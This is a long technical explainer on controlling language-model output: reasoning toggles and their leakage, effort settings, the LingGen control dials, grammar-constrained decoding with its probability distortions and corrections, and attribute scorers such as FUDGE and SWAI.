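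The improved recipe uses 140,000 examples and teaches reasoning before introducing the mixture. Compared with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples, it shortened off-mode answers on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reduced reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63 percent. But off-mode accuracy fell from 81 to 61 percent on a second test, of science and engineering questions, even though the paper describes the recipe as maintaining accuracy. The drop suggests that some of the leaked reasoning was useful.

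Newer and larger models also write out reasoning when it is switched off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models and counted only answers that contained a step of inference, not those that just restated the question or a relevant fact. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, wrote out such steps in 99.9 percent of its answers to open-ended questions. Across the models, this happened least on yes-or-no questions and more on multiple choice. On open-ended questions, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers from almost zero to about 40 percent, averaged over the five models that let users turn reasoning off fully. It also lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

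Whether this matters depends on why someone uses the switch. If the telephone company wants shorter and cheaper replies, turning reasoning off produces them. But if it wants to keep customers from seeing the assistant's reasoning, which might quote their records, turning reasoning off could backfire, because leaked reasoning appears in the reply itself rather than in a block that software can hide.

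### Why a toggle carries no guarantee

A toggle works because training has made one kind of text likely after a certain marker, but nothing enforces this during generation. After an empty reasoning block, softmax still gives a nonzero probability to "wait", which could restart the reasoning. A low average error on the training examples doesn't rule out a bad reply to a new prompt. Testing can measure how often the toggle fails, or at best provide a statistical guarantee.

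Later training can also weaken the association. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B further on mathematics, always with reasoning off, and rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy on competition problems rose from 17 to 43 percent, and its answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Reflection words rose from 1.3 per answer to 13.0, compared with roughly 120 to 130 in the original model with reasoning on. The model's activations also moved towards their reasoning-on pattern, by 56 percent of the original distance between the two modes. When Zhu and colleagues restored a small part of the activations to their original values, three quarters of the improvement disappeared.

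Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, got a similar result with three models and three training methods. In nine versions that had improved in off mode, they pushed the activations back towards the original off state, which removed 42 to 79 percent of the accuracy gain. So if the telephone company fine-tunes a model with the switch off and gets better answers, it should check whether the switch still works.

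One remedy, used in *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), is to give each mode its own copy of the feed-forward layers, which make up much of the network. The mark always selects the matching copy. In off mode, this reduced reflection words and shortened the answers, but the modes still share the attention layers, and the text is still sampled.

The rest of the prompt can also override a mark. CTRL's code for a politics forum normally produced English, but when Keskar and colleagues added a French opening, the model continued in French, a combination they hadn't found in the training data. That result was welcome, but a similar override would be less welcome in an assistant with its reasoning switched off. If a customer wrote "explain step by step how you got this figure", the assistant might reason step by step despite the switch.

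Finally, a toggle covers only distinctions that somebody marked in training, apart from codes that some models learn without labels. No developer marked texts according to whether they reveal a particular company's login codes, so there is no switch for that. Models sometimes generalize a little further. The Qwen3 developers found that, after their mixed training, they could also cut reasoning off at a chosen length and still get an answer, although they hadn't trained the model to do this.

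### Effort levels in late 2026

When a reasoning switch has several levels, their names are a poor guide to how much reasoning a model will do. In the reliability test *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), two OpenAI models differed widely at low effort, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging 14 reasoning tokens and GPT-6.1 Sol averaging 79. Some levels are also duplicates, as in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on companies' data work, which lists Kimi K3 as treating "medium" as "high".

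More effort usually, but not always, improves results. In *Argo-Bench*, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did best at medium. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on a particle physics analysis three times at each effort level. No low-effort run scored more than 11 percent of what an expert's analysis scored. The averages at medium, high and max were 36, 49 and 38 percent, but the medium runs ranged from 8 to 89 percent, so three runs are far too few to rank these levels. The max runs cost about twice as much as the medium runs.

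Raising the effort setting can also make a model perform worse. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared default and high effort in six models. High effort raised five models' teamwork scores by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks that required initiative, Kimi wrote 26 percent more at high effort but used its tools less. It also read less of the shared workspace, so it missed problems that nobody had assigned to it. Its success rate on these tasks fell from 52 to 27 percent.

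### LingGen: forty dials

In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) replaced the switch with 40 numerical settings, including the number of words, the number of sentences, the share of distinct words and the age at which people typically learn the words used. They started from a small model with 350 million weights and trained it on 6.8 million short texts. Fixed algorithms measured all 40 properties of each text, so, as with CTRL, nobody had to label the texts by hand.

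An encoder turns the requested values into one vector. It converts each value Lᵢ into a vector, Eᵢ = W · Lᵢ + b, and adds a second vector that identifies the setting, since 2.0 means something different for sentence count than for word count. A small two-layer network then combines information across the settings, and the encoder takes the largest value in each coordinate across them. It converts the result to the right size and adds it to the vector of the start-of-text token, where all later tokens can access it through attention. Adding it elsewhere, for example to every token, worked worse.

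Most users will want to set only a few of the dials. During training, LingGen therefore hides a random share ρ of the settings for each text, drawn from the distribution

p(ρ) = 5/(1 − 2⁻⁵) · 1/(1 + ρ)⁶, for ρ between 0 and 1

With this formula, about three quarters of the draws hide less than 30 percent of the settings, and about a tenth hide more than half. The model therefore trains mostly with most of the settings visible, but sometimes with very few.

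Elgaar and Amiri tested LingGen on target values from real texts, expressed in standard deviations from the training average. Across tests with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 active settings, LingGen's mean squared error averaged 1.08. The base model without any control scored 2.00, and Llama 3.1-70B, a much larger model that received the targets in a prompt, scored 3.11. On this scale, two unrelated texts would differ by about 2, and a text that was exactly average in every respect would have an error of about 1, so LingGen's overall score is less impressive than it looks.

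Some individual settings still worked very well. LingGen missed the requested word count by 1.76 words on average, compared with 14.08 without control and 10.43 for Llama. An earlier method called PTG had a lower error than LingGen when all 40 settings were active (0.60 against 0.90), but a much higher error when only one was (2.11 against 1.17).

The settings also interfere with each other. Elgaar and Amiri compared tests with and without each setting and found that requesting a certain share of distinct words made it harder to hit the requested length and reading level. Setting the number of sentences made it easier to control the words per sentence but harder to control the number of dependent clauses. The test targets came from real texts, so every combination was possible, but someone choosing settings by hand could easily request an impossible combination, such as a six-word reply with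 four dependent clauses. The tests also stopped at 100 tokens. Adding a 41st setting would require a new algorithm to measure it and more training.

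## Grammar constraints: output that must follow a formal rule

Control codes and toggles make some tokens more likely but leave every token possible. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the rule, so the telephone company's software always receives a record it can read. The method needs no training, but it does need access to the next-token distribution, so a company that rents its model can use the method only if the provider has built it in.

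### Masking, one token at a time

The rule usually takes the form of a grammar, a set of instructions for building every allowed text. Suppose the company wants only its yes-or-no field, in JSON, a common plain-text data format. Two instructions are enough, with the vertical bar meaning "or":

record → {"human": value}

value → true | false

At each step, a parser finds where the text so far stands in the grammar and lists the tokens that may come next. The decoder masks every other token by setting its probability to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, and draws a token.

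At the start, only the opening brace is legal, so it gets a probability of 1, even though the model's most probable first word may be "Sure". The field name and the colon are forced in the same way. The model then has a choice of value. Suppose it gives 0.5 to "yes", 0.2 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and the remaining 0.2 to other tokens. Only "true" and "false" are legal, so their probabilities are divided by their total of 0.3 and become 0.67 and 0.33. After either one, the model can only produce the closing brace and then the end token.

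In symbols, with mᵢ as the total probability of the legal tokens at step i (0.3 in the example), the masked distribution is

q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / mᵢ if xᵢ is legal, and 0 otherwise

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call a token legal if the text can still be completed after it in at least one way that satisfies the rule. By choosing only legal tokens, the decoder never reaches a dead end. The end token becomes legal only when the record is complete, so every finished output is guaranteed to follow the grammar.

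A machine with a fixed number of states can track a flat record like this one, but nested brackets need a parser with a stack, a memory that grows with the depth of the nesting. Tokens complicate parsing because they rarely match the grammar's units. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula language with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After a model writes "bv", the parser can't advance because no operator is complete. The software therefore also runs a lexer, which tracks partly written units and here allows only those three operators.

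The rule can cover more than syntax. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) built a parser for a strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua that tracks which variables exist at each point in a program and their types. With some further limits on the language, every finished script is guaranteed to run without errors and to stop. They used it to generate new mechanics for a video game, where no programmer checks the code before it runs, though the guarantee doesn't cover whether the game is fun to play.

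### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee doesn't cover replies that hit the length limit, and masking can make such replies more common. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured how often masked code generation hits a time or length limit. Their checker allowed only TypeScript programs with correct syntax and types, and each run stopped after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. At low temperature, the small model Gemma-2-2B hit one of these limits on 9.5 percent of runs with the checker and on none without it, when tested on MBPP, a set of programming problems.

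Qwen-2.5-32B hit a limit in only 3.5 percent of runs on another set, HumanEval, yet the share of its programs that passed all the tests fell from 82.3 to 72.3 percent. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the drop to rules that are too narrow. The checker rejected some valid programs, such as those in which a function calls another defined further down. When the model would normally write such a call next, masking forces it into code it would almost never write, and the text often degenerates from there. In a controlled test with syntax rules, a complete grammar raised the pass rate by 2.5 percent for a model with 32 billion weights and by up to 54 percent for one with 2 billion. Incomplete grammars cut it by up to 97 percent.

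The telephone company could make the same mistake by leaving "other" off its list of complaint types. The model would then have to file an unusual complaint under a wrong heading.

Correct form doesn't make the content true either. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return the answer in JSON. With masking, it returned valid JSON containing 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. The correct answer is x = 14.

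### How masking shifts the odds

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the texts that the rule allows. Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with strings of five bits. The rule allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 legal strings out of 32. The model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each bit, so every string has a probability of 1/32. If we removed the illegal strings and kept the model's preferences among the rest, each legal string would have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

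To see why, multiply the masked probabilities over all n steps:

q(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ)

At the first step both bits are legal, so m₁ = 1. After a 0, only another 0 is legal, and the model gives it a probability of 1/2 at each of the four remaining steps. The product is therefore 1/16, and dividing by it raises the probability of 00000 from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, every bit is legal at every step, so the product is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32.

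The correct calculation divides the probability of every legal text by the same number, the total probability M of all legal texts, which is 17/32 here. Masking instead divides each text's probability by the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, which varies from text to text. It therefore favors texts along paths where the model would most likely have broken the rule.

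*AdapTrack*, by Li, Li and Li (2025), shows how much damage this can do with an example from programming. A programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, at 57.44 percent, is "matrix_rank", which this version no longer has. Its second choice, at 19.21 percent, is the correct "linalg.matrix_rank". The token "matrix" is legal because other functions in the library begin that way, and the model picks it 60 percent of the time. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59 percent, but the mask forbids it, so the model must choose among the remaining tokens. As a result, the probability of "matrix_power", a function that does something else, rises from 0.20 percent to 57.70 percent.

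The same thing can happen with complaint types. Suppose the model is about to write "Billing error", but the company's list has only "Billing address change" and "Wrong charge". The grammar allows "Billing" but then forbids "error", so the model has to complete the label as "Billing address change", even though the customer never mentioned an address.

### Getting the model's own odds back

Rejection sampling removes the distortion. The unmodified model writes a whole text, and the software checks it against the rule and starts again if it fails. Each legal text then comes out with exactly the correct probability, p(x)/M. This works for any rule that a program can check on a finished text, including rules that no grammar can express.

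The method takes extra time because it needs 1/M attempts on average. That is 1.9 attempts for the five-bit strings, and less than 1.1 for a model that gets a format right 93 percent of the time, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's test without masking. But some rules are much harder to satisfy by chance. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) asked for 30-token texts that contain the string "amazing". Their base model, Gemma-2B, produced one about once in 435 attempts. If the software stops after a fixed number of attempts, it may have no valid text to return.

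Training cannot, in general, make a model produce the correct distribution directly, as Kim and colleagues (ICLR 2025) prove under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. This assumption means that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but can't quickly determine whether one exists. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text. They show that there is a quickly computable language model and a quickly checkable rule for which no quickly computable token-by-token model has the correct distribution.

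The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. In the ideal distribution, a puzzle has a nonzero probability exactly when it has a solution. Anyone with a token-by-token model of that distribution could quickly learn whether a puzzle was solvable by checking the probabilities the model gave to the puzzle's tokens, which would contradict the assumption.

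The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it does not show that every rule is one. For the five-bit strings, a model that starts with 0 with probability 1/17 is exactly right. Under any rule, however, ordinary fine-tuning cannot completely rule out a text, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Kim and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing the output follows a rule requires some step at run time.

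Their method, GUARD, combines the two. It first trains a copy of the model to approximate the ideal distribution g, and then applies rejection sampling to the copy. A second theorem relates the quality of the copy, a, to the quality of the final output, s, and to the acceptance rate A, which is the share of attempts that pass:

KL(g ‖ a) = KL(g ‖ s) − log A

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that reduces the left side puts a tighter limit on both the distortion and the waiting time. For "amazing", the acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416, or from 435 attempts per text to about 2.4. In a second test, GPT-2 had to give stories with sad openings a happy ending, as judged by a classifier, and the rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306. (Softer preferences, such as a somewhat warmer tone, are a job for attribute scorers.)

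Asking for the word "amazing" in a prompt also raised the acceptance rate, without any training. But the resulting texts were more alike, and the word tended to appear near the start. The best results came from using the prompt only to start the training. GUARD takes a lot of training to set up, though. The first experiment used 800,000 sampled texts, and a new rule would need a newly trained copy of the model.

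AdapTrack corrects token probabilities during decoding without changing the model's weights. For each partial text it visits, it estimates how likely the unmodified model would be to finish the text legally. This estimate starts at 1 and drops whenever the algorithm finds forbidden continuations. After each drop, the algorithm reconsiders the tokens it has already chosen. If a token's corrected probability has fallen from p to p′, the algorithm keeps the token with probability p′/p and otherwise goes back and picks a different one. In the PyTorch case, finding that "rank" is forbidden lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 percent, so the algorithm keeps "matrix" less than 1 percent of the time and will usually end up at "linalg.matrix_rank".

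On the five-bit strings, this gives exactly the right answer. The model starts with 0 half the time. As the algorithm finds more forbidden bits, the corrected probability of that 0 falls to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17. The chance of never backtracking is 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/5 · 5/9 · 9/17, which is 1/17. In general, the proof in *AdapTrack* covers only sequences that the algorithm has explored, because the algorithm treats all unexplored sequences as legal.

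AdapTrack's gains are largest when the model's most likely answer is out of date. Li and colleagues collected 419 TensorFlow functions that need a longer name in version 2 and checked whether a model's top suggestion was correct for that version. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B was right 6 percent of the time without a mask, 11 percent with one, and 51 percent with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, accuracy rose from 31 percent with masking to 42 percent with AdapTrack. The improvement was much smaller on general programming problems. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's pass rate on HumanEval rose from 64 to 69 percent.

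In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues published SHIM, a correction that needs less computation. The ideal correction multiplies each legal token's probability by the chance that the unmodified model would finish legally after it. For the first bit in the example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which changes the odds of 0 against 1 from even to 1 to 16. Nobody can compute this chance exactly for a real model and grammar, so SHIM estimates it from the state of the parser, the state of the lexer and the candidate token. It learns from 1,000 texts that the model wrote without a mask, each labelled as legal or not, and fitting takes at most five minutes. SHIM only changes the odds among tokens that the mask allows, so the output is still guaranteed to follow the grammar.

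In tests with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars for formulas, SHIM's simpler version had an average KL divergence of 0.038 from the correct distribution, compared with 0.165 for masking and 0.351 for an older method that learns from repeated sampling. (Masking in the five-bit example has a divergence of 0.47.) SHIM took 2.5 seconds per text, about the same as plain masking, while the older method took 16.6. On database queries, a harder test, SHIM was closer to the correct distribution on three of four queries, but plain masking did better on the one that combined several tables. Because SHIM learns from the model's unmasked texts, it probably can't learn much about a rule that the model almost never satisfies by itself.

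### Does masking make answers worse?

Practitioners mostly care whether the answers are right, and the 2026 findings on how masking affects accuracy seem to conflict. In March, Reddy and colleagues reported that masking badly hurts reasoning. In April, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attributed most of the loss in accuracy to the prompt. In October, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reported that masking matches or improves accuracy when everything else stays the same.

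Reddy and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion weights on mathematics and logic problems. They argue that each masked step moves the model away from its own distribution by a KL divergence of log(1/mᵢ), where mᵢ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens, and that these divergences add up over the text. If the mask forces a brace where the model was about to write "The answer is", the model has to continue from text it would hardly ever have produced. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights on school and competition mathematics and on a letter puzzle.

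The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt asked for JSON. MATH500 contains competition problems and GSM8K contains school problems.

| Study | Test | Model | No mask | Mask | Answers in broken JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | MATH500 | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8 | 47.6 | Can count as right |
| Reddy and colleagues | MATH500 | Qwen2.5-14B | 47.0 | 47.6 | Count as wrong |
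| Lee and colleagues | MATH500 | Qwen3-8B | 74.9 | 68.4 | Can count as right |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GSM8K, reasoning inside the JSON | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 90.9 | Count as wrong |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GSM8K, reasoning before the JSON | Qwen3-8B | 89.4 | 91.4 | Count as wrong |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the outputs are scored. The first two rows have the same model, the same problems and the same masked result. Masking lowers the score by 23 points if the grader accepts right answers found in broken records, but doesn't lower it if the grader rejects those records. In the fourth row, only 63 percent of the unmasked outputs were JSON in the required form, so most of the large gain comes from repairing the format. Some of the failures were valid JSON wrapped in code-block markers. The telephone company's software can't use a broken record, so the stricter scoring is the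 relevant one there. But the first row shows how much of the model's ability masking fails to bring out.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't lower accuracy when the prompt and the model's reasoning are fixed and the one correct answer, y*, satisfies the rule. Masking changes the probability of y* from p(y*) to p(y*) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ), which can't be smaller because each m is at most 1. The same formula produced the distortion, but the two results are compatible. In the PyTorch case, masking raised the probability of the correct function from 19.21 to 20.12 percent while raising that of a wrong one to 57.70 percent. The theorem compares masking with no masking when every illegal output counts as wrong. Rejection sampling can do better than both. For example, it gives the string 10110 a probability of 1/17, compared with 1/32 with or without masking.

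The theorem holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that has to reason inside the record, which is where small models lose the most accuracy. One test was to join the last letters of four names. Qwen3-1.7B solved 9.8 percent of these puzzles when it reasoned inside a JSON field with masking throughout, and 65.2 percent when it reasoned in ordinary text and only the final answer was masked JSON. The larger Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside the JSON, with 79.6 percent against 76.4.

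Lee and colleagues measured separately how much accuracy models lose when asked for a format and how much they lose when masking enforces it. Across six downloadable models, three reasoning tests and four formats, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. For JSON on MATH500, masking lowered accuracy by about 4 more points on average, while Reddy and colleagues found losses of between 9 and 28 points from the same step. Both studies gave credit for correct answers in malformed output, so scoring can't explain this gap. Lee and colleagues used mostly newer models, and most of their prompts included examples of the format, which would make the required tokens more probable. That seems the most likely reason, but nobody has tested it on the same models.

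Masking helps most when the rule contains information about the answer. In the letter puzzle, forcing Llama3-8B to write valid JSON after free reasoning left its accuracy at 53.6 percent, because its JSON was already valid. Requiring exactly four letters raised its accuracy to 71.0 percent. In one case, a model had found the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the rule made it add the missing letter. A list of permitted complaint types also contains such information. Rules about the reasoning are less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped a little, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on a set of competition problems.

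Even the names of the fields affect the answers, since the model conditions on them as it writes. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed the name of one enforced field from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show the reasoning. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81 to 89 percent and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 61 to 48 percent. All of these outputs had a valid form.

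The three papers agree that the practical remedy is to let the model reason freely first and mask only the final record. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unrestricted draft, then put the draft in the prompt for a second, masked pass. This raised a model with 1 billion weights from 15 to 39 percent on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-14B from 47.6 to 58.6 percent on MATH500. Qwen2.5-14B scored 76.0 percent with a plain prompt and no required format, so the draft recovered less than half of the loss. Lee and colleagues found that a second pass works, as does a hidden chain of thought before the record. The second pass also helped with prose. When Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, its quality score dropped by 6.8 points in a single pass, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely first and reformatted afterwards.

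### Masking in commercial services

OpenAI and Anthropic build constrained decoding for JSON into their services. A company that runs its own model can use free software instead. Özgü and colleagues note that the masking tool XGrammar is built into vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models.

Lee and colleagues tried the built-in features on four small commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast offered masking only for JSON, and their average accuracy was 1.6 and 4.3 points higher with it than with free text. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano could also follow grammars for other formats, with mixed results. On MATH500, its accuracy rose 2.2 points with masked JSON but fell 59.4 points with masked XML, an older data format. Asking for XML without masking lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. The telephone company should therefore use JSON where it can and test any other format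 before relying on it. It should also describe the format in the prompt, even though the mask enforces it. When the prompt didn't mention the format, masking produced incoherent output, so Lee and colleagues left that combination out.

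## Attribute scorers: FUDGE and its successors

A classifier can learn to recognize politeness from labelled examples, even though nobody can write a grammar for it. An attribute scorer uses such a classifier during generation, where "attribute" is the field's usual word for a property such as tone or topic. At each step, the scorer estimates how likely each next token is to lead to a text with the attribute, and the decoder shifts probability towards high-scoring tokens. The generator's weights stay unchanged, but somebody has to build the scorer, and, as with masking, the decoder needs access to the next-token distribution.

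### The Bayes rule for guided decoding

Let a stand for "the finished text has the property". We want the probability of the next token given the text so far and given a. Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of the model's ordinary probabilities:

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, a) = p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · p(a | x₁, …, xᵢ) / p(a | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its score. The score, p(a | x₁, …, xᵢ), is the chance that the finished text will have the property if this token comes next.

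Suppose the model has written "The film was", only three words can follow, and we want a negative review:

| Next word | Old probability | Score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.31 |
| dreadful | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.61 |

The products add up to 0.295, and dividing each product by this sum gives the last column. The sum is also the denominator in the formula, which is the chance that a review with this opening will be negative if we don't steer the model. The probability of "fine" hardly changes because its score is close to 0.295, the average score. A grammar mask is a crude version of the same rule, with a score of 0 for illegal tokens and 1 for the rest.

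With exact scores, this method samples from the same distribution as rejection sampling, without the wasted attempts. When we multiply the formula over all the steps, each denominator cancels the score from the step before, which leaves p(x₁, …, xₙ) · p(a | x₁, …, xₙ) / p(a). If the property is a clear yes or no, a text that lacks it has a final score of 0 and can never appear, so an exact scorer would guarantee the property. But computing exact scores would require accounting for every possible continuation of every unfinished text, so in practice people train an approximate scorer.

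### FUDGE

The best-known scorer of this kind is *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation), by Yang and Klein (2021). They trained it on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the whole text, so a text of 50 tokens supplies 50 training examples. The scorer learns to predict the property before it appears. In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth.

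In another test, GPT-2 Medium had to stay on one of seven topics, such as space or politics, each defined by a list of words. Yang and Klein generated 420 texts of 80 tokens and counted related words that weren't on the list, because repeating the list would otherwise count as success. FUDGE's texts contained 0.59 such words on average, compared with 0.22 without steering and 0.48 for the method of *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which uses a classifier to adjust the model's activations. Directly raising the scores of the listed words gave 0.14, and the text often ended up repeating those words. In a side-by-side comparison, human raters judged 78 percent of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 16 percent of the unsteered ones.

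Fluency fell only slightly. The usual measure is perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model assigns the text a lower probability. It rose from 37.1 to 40.7.

Scoring every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so FUDGE scores only the generator's 200 most probable tokens at each step. The 420 texts still required about 6.7 million scores, but the scorer is a small network, so this took 15 minutes on one graphics card. The activation method took a few hours. A scorer also works with any other generator that divides text into the same tokens.

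Like CTRL's codes, FUDGE is now mostly of historical interest, but its rule has remained more useful than its software. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) applied the rule with ready-made text classifiers, about 10,000 of which were already available on one popular website. This avoids training a new classifier, but ready-made classifiers usually learn from complete texts, so their scores for half a sentence aren't quite the forecasts of the finished text that the rule requires.

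### How small errors build up

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use a toy language to show what happens when the scorer is slightly wrong. A model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, all equally probable, and the target is a string without c. With an exact scorer, a and b each have a probability of 1/2 at every step. If the scorer overrates every string that ends in a by 10 percent, the probability of a rises to 1.1/2.1, or 0.524. A string of 100 letters then has two or three extra a's on average, which is well within chance variation. A string of 10,000 letters has about 240 extra, while chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 100, so almost all outputs have a number of a's that the correct distribution would hardly ever produce. The strings still meet the target, since none of them contains a c.

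A scorer whose score is late can fail to steer at all. In a second example, the model generates zeros and ones with equal probability, and the target distribution has 73 percent ones. If the scorer always lags one token behind, it gives both candidates the same score, so the output stays half zeros and half ones. A politeness scorer that detected a rude word only after the model had generated it would have the same problem.

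The proposed remedy lets the decoder backtrack by sometimes deleting the last token. Deletion is more likely when the text's current score is higher than its possible continuations justify. If an exact check of the finished text is available and the scorer is never off by more than a fixed factor, the output distribution can be made as close to the correct one as we like. However, the running time grows at least with the square of the text's length, so long replies take a lot of computation.

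### Turning up the strength

When the effect is weak, raising the scores to a power gives them more weight. Squaring the scores in the film review raises the probability of "dreadful" from 0.61 to 0.85. But the result no longer follows from Bayes' rule, and it favors the most blatant examples of the property over typical ones.

In FUDGE's topic test, the strength setting is roughly the number of listed words the decoder tries to include. Raising it from 4 to 8 increased the count of related words from 0.59 to 0.76, but also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5. A telephone company that raises the strength setting for politeness will probably get replies that thank the customer in every sentence.

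### A word table in place of a scorer

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, January 2026) replaces the trained scorer with a table of token scores. Its method, SWAI, counts how often each token occurs in texts with the property and in texts without it, and computes the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds. It divides this by its standard error so that a rare token can't get a high value from a few chance occurrences. In a collection of requests between Wikipedia editors, "Thanks" has the highest value for politeness and "why" the highest for impoliteness.

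At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable tokens, picks the half with the highest values in the table, and adds 1.5 to their scores before softmax. This multiplies their odds against the other tokens by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If "dreadful" were the only favored word in the film review, its probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.53. Looking up a value takes almost no computation, but the values don't depend on the surrounding sentence, so SWAI doesn't predict whether the finished text will have the attribute, as FUDGE does.

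An and colleagues tested SWAI on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Task | Method | Judged correct (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an article at one of three reading levels | Prompt | 37.1 | 11.99 |
| Rewrite an article at one of three reading levels | SWAI | 84.5 | 8.88 |
| Make a request polite, neutral or impolite | Prompt | 56.7 | 18.58 |
| Make a request polite, neutral or impolite | SWAI | 77.2 | 25.92 |

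The gain on reading level was large, and fluency improved. On politeness, the gain was smaller and fluency got worse. However, the comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage because An and colleagues used the version of Llama without instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model would presumably score much higher than 37 percent, which is close to the 33 percent that guessing would give.

The table itself clearly steers the text. When An and colleagues shuffled its values among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they asked for elementary texts but used the table for advanced ones, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 9.5 percent. Accuracy also depends on the strength. Adding 1.0 instead of 1.5 gave 64.7 percent on reading level, and adding 2.0 or more also lowered accuracy, apparently because the text became less coherent and the judge could no longer identify its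 intended level.

### Several attributes at once

With two attributes, the simplest approach is to multiply the scores, as Yang and Klein did for metre and rhyme. This is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text so far. If they are nearly the same attribute, like "romantic" and "loving", multiplying counts the same evidence twice and roughly squares the score. If they exclude each other, the probability of both is 0, but the product can be much higher. For example, a half-written review with a 50 percent chance of ending up positive and a 50 percent chance of ending up negative gets 0.25 for being both.

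Li, Yang and colleagues, in *C3TG*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, handle up to 17 emotions, styles, tones and topics in two phases. For the first phase, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 for each attribute. The user gives each attribute i a weight λᵢ, and the decoder mixes the copies' next-token distributions Qᵢ:

P(x) ∝ Q₁(x)^(λ₁/Λ) · Q₂(x)^(λ₂/Λ) · … · Qₙ(x)^(λₙ/Λ), where Λ is the sum of the weights

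This weighted geometric mean is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from the copies. It differs from the Bayes rule in using neither a forecast about the finished text nor the original model's probabilities. It also can't resolve a conflict between the copies. If the joy model gives "laughed" 0.8 and "froze" 0.2, while the fear model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, an equally weighted mixture gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Whichever word the decoder draws will suit one emotion much better than the other.

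The second phase therefore rewrites the finished text. Classifiers measure how far each attribute is from its target and how much the attributes meant to stay fixed have changed. A language model turns these measurements into instructions, such as "make the text more joyful but keep the theme of courage", and the generator follows them to revise the text in up to three stages.

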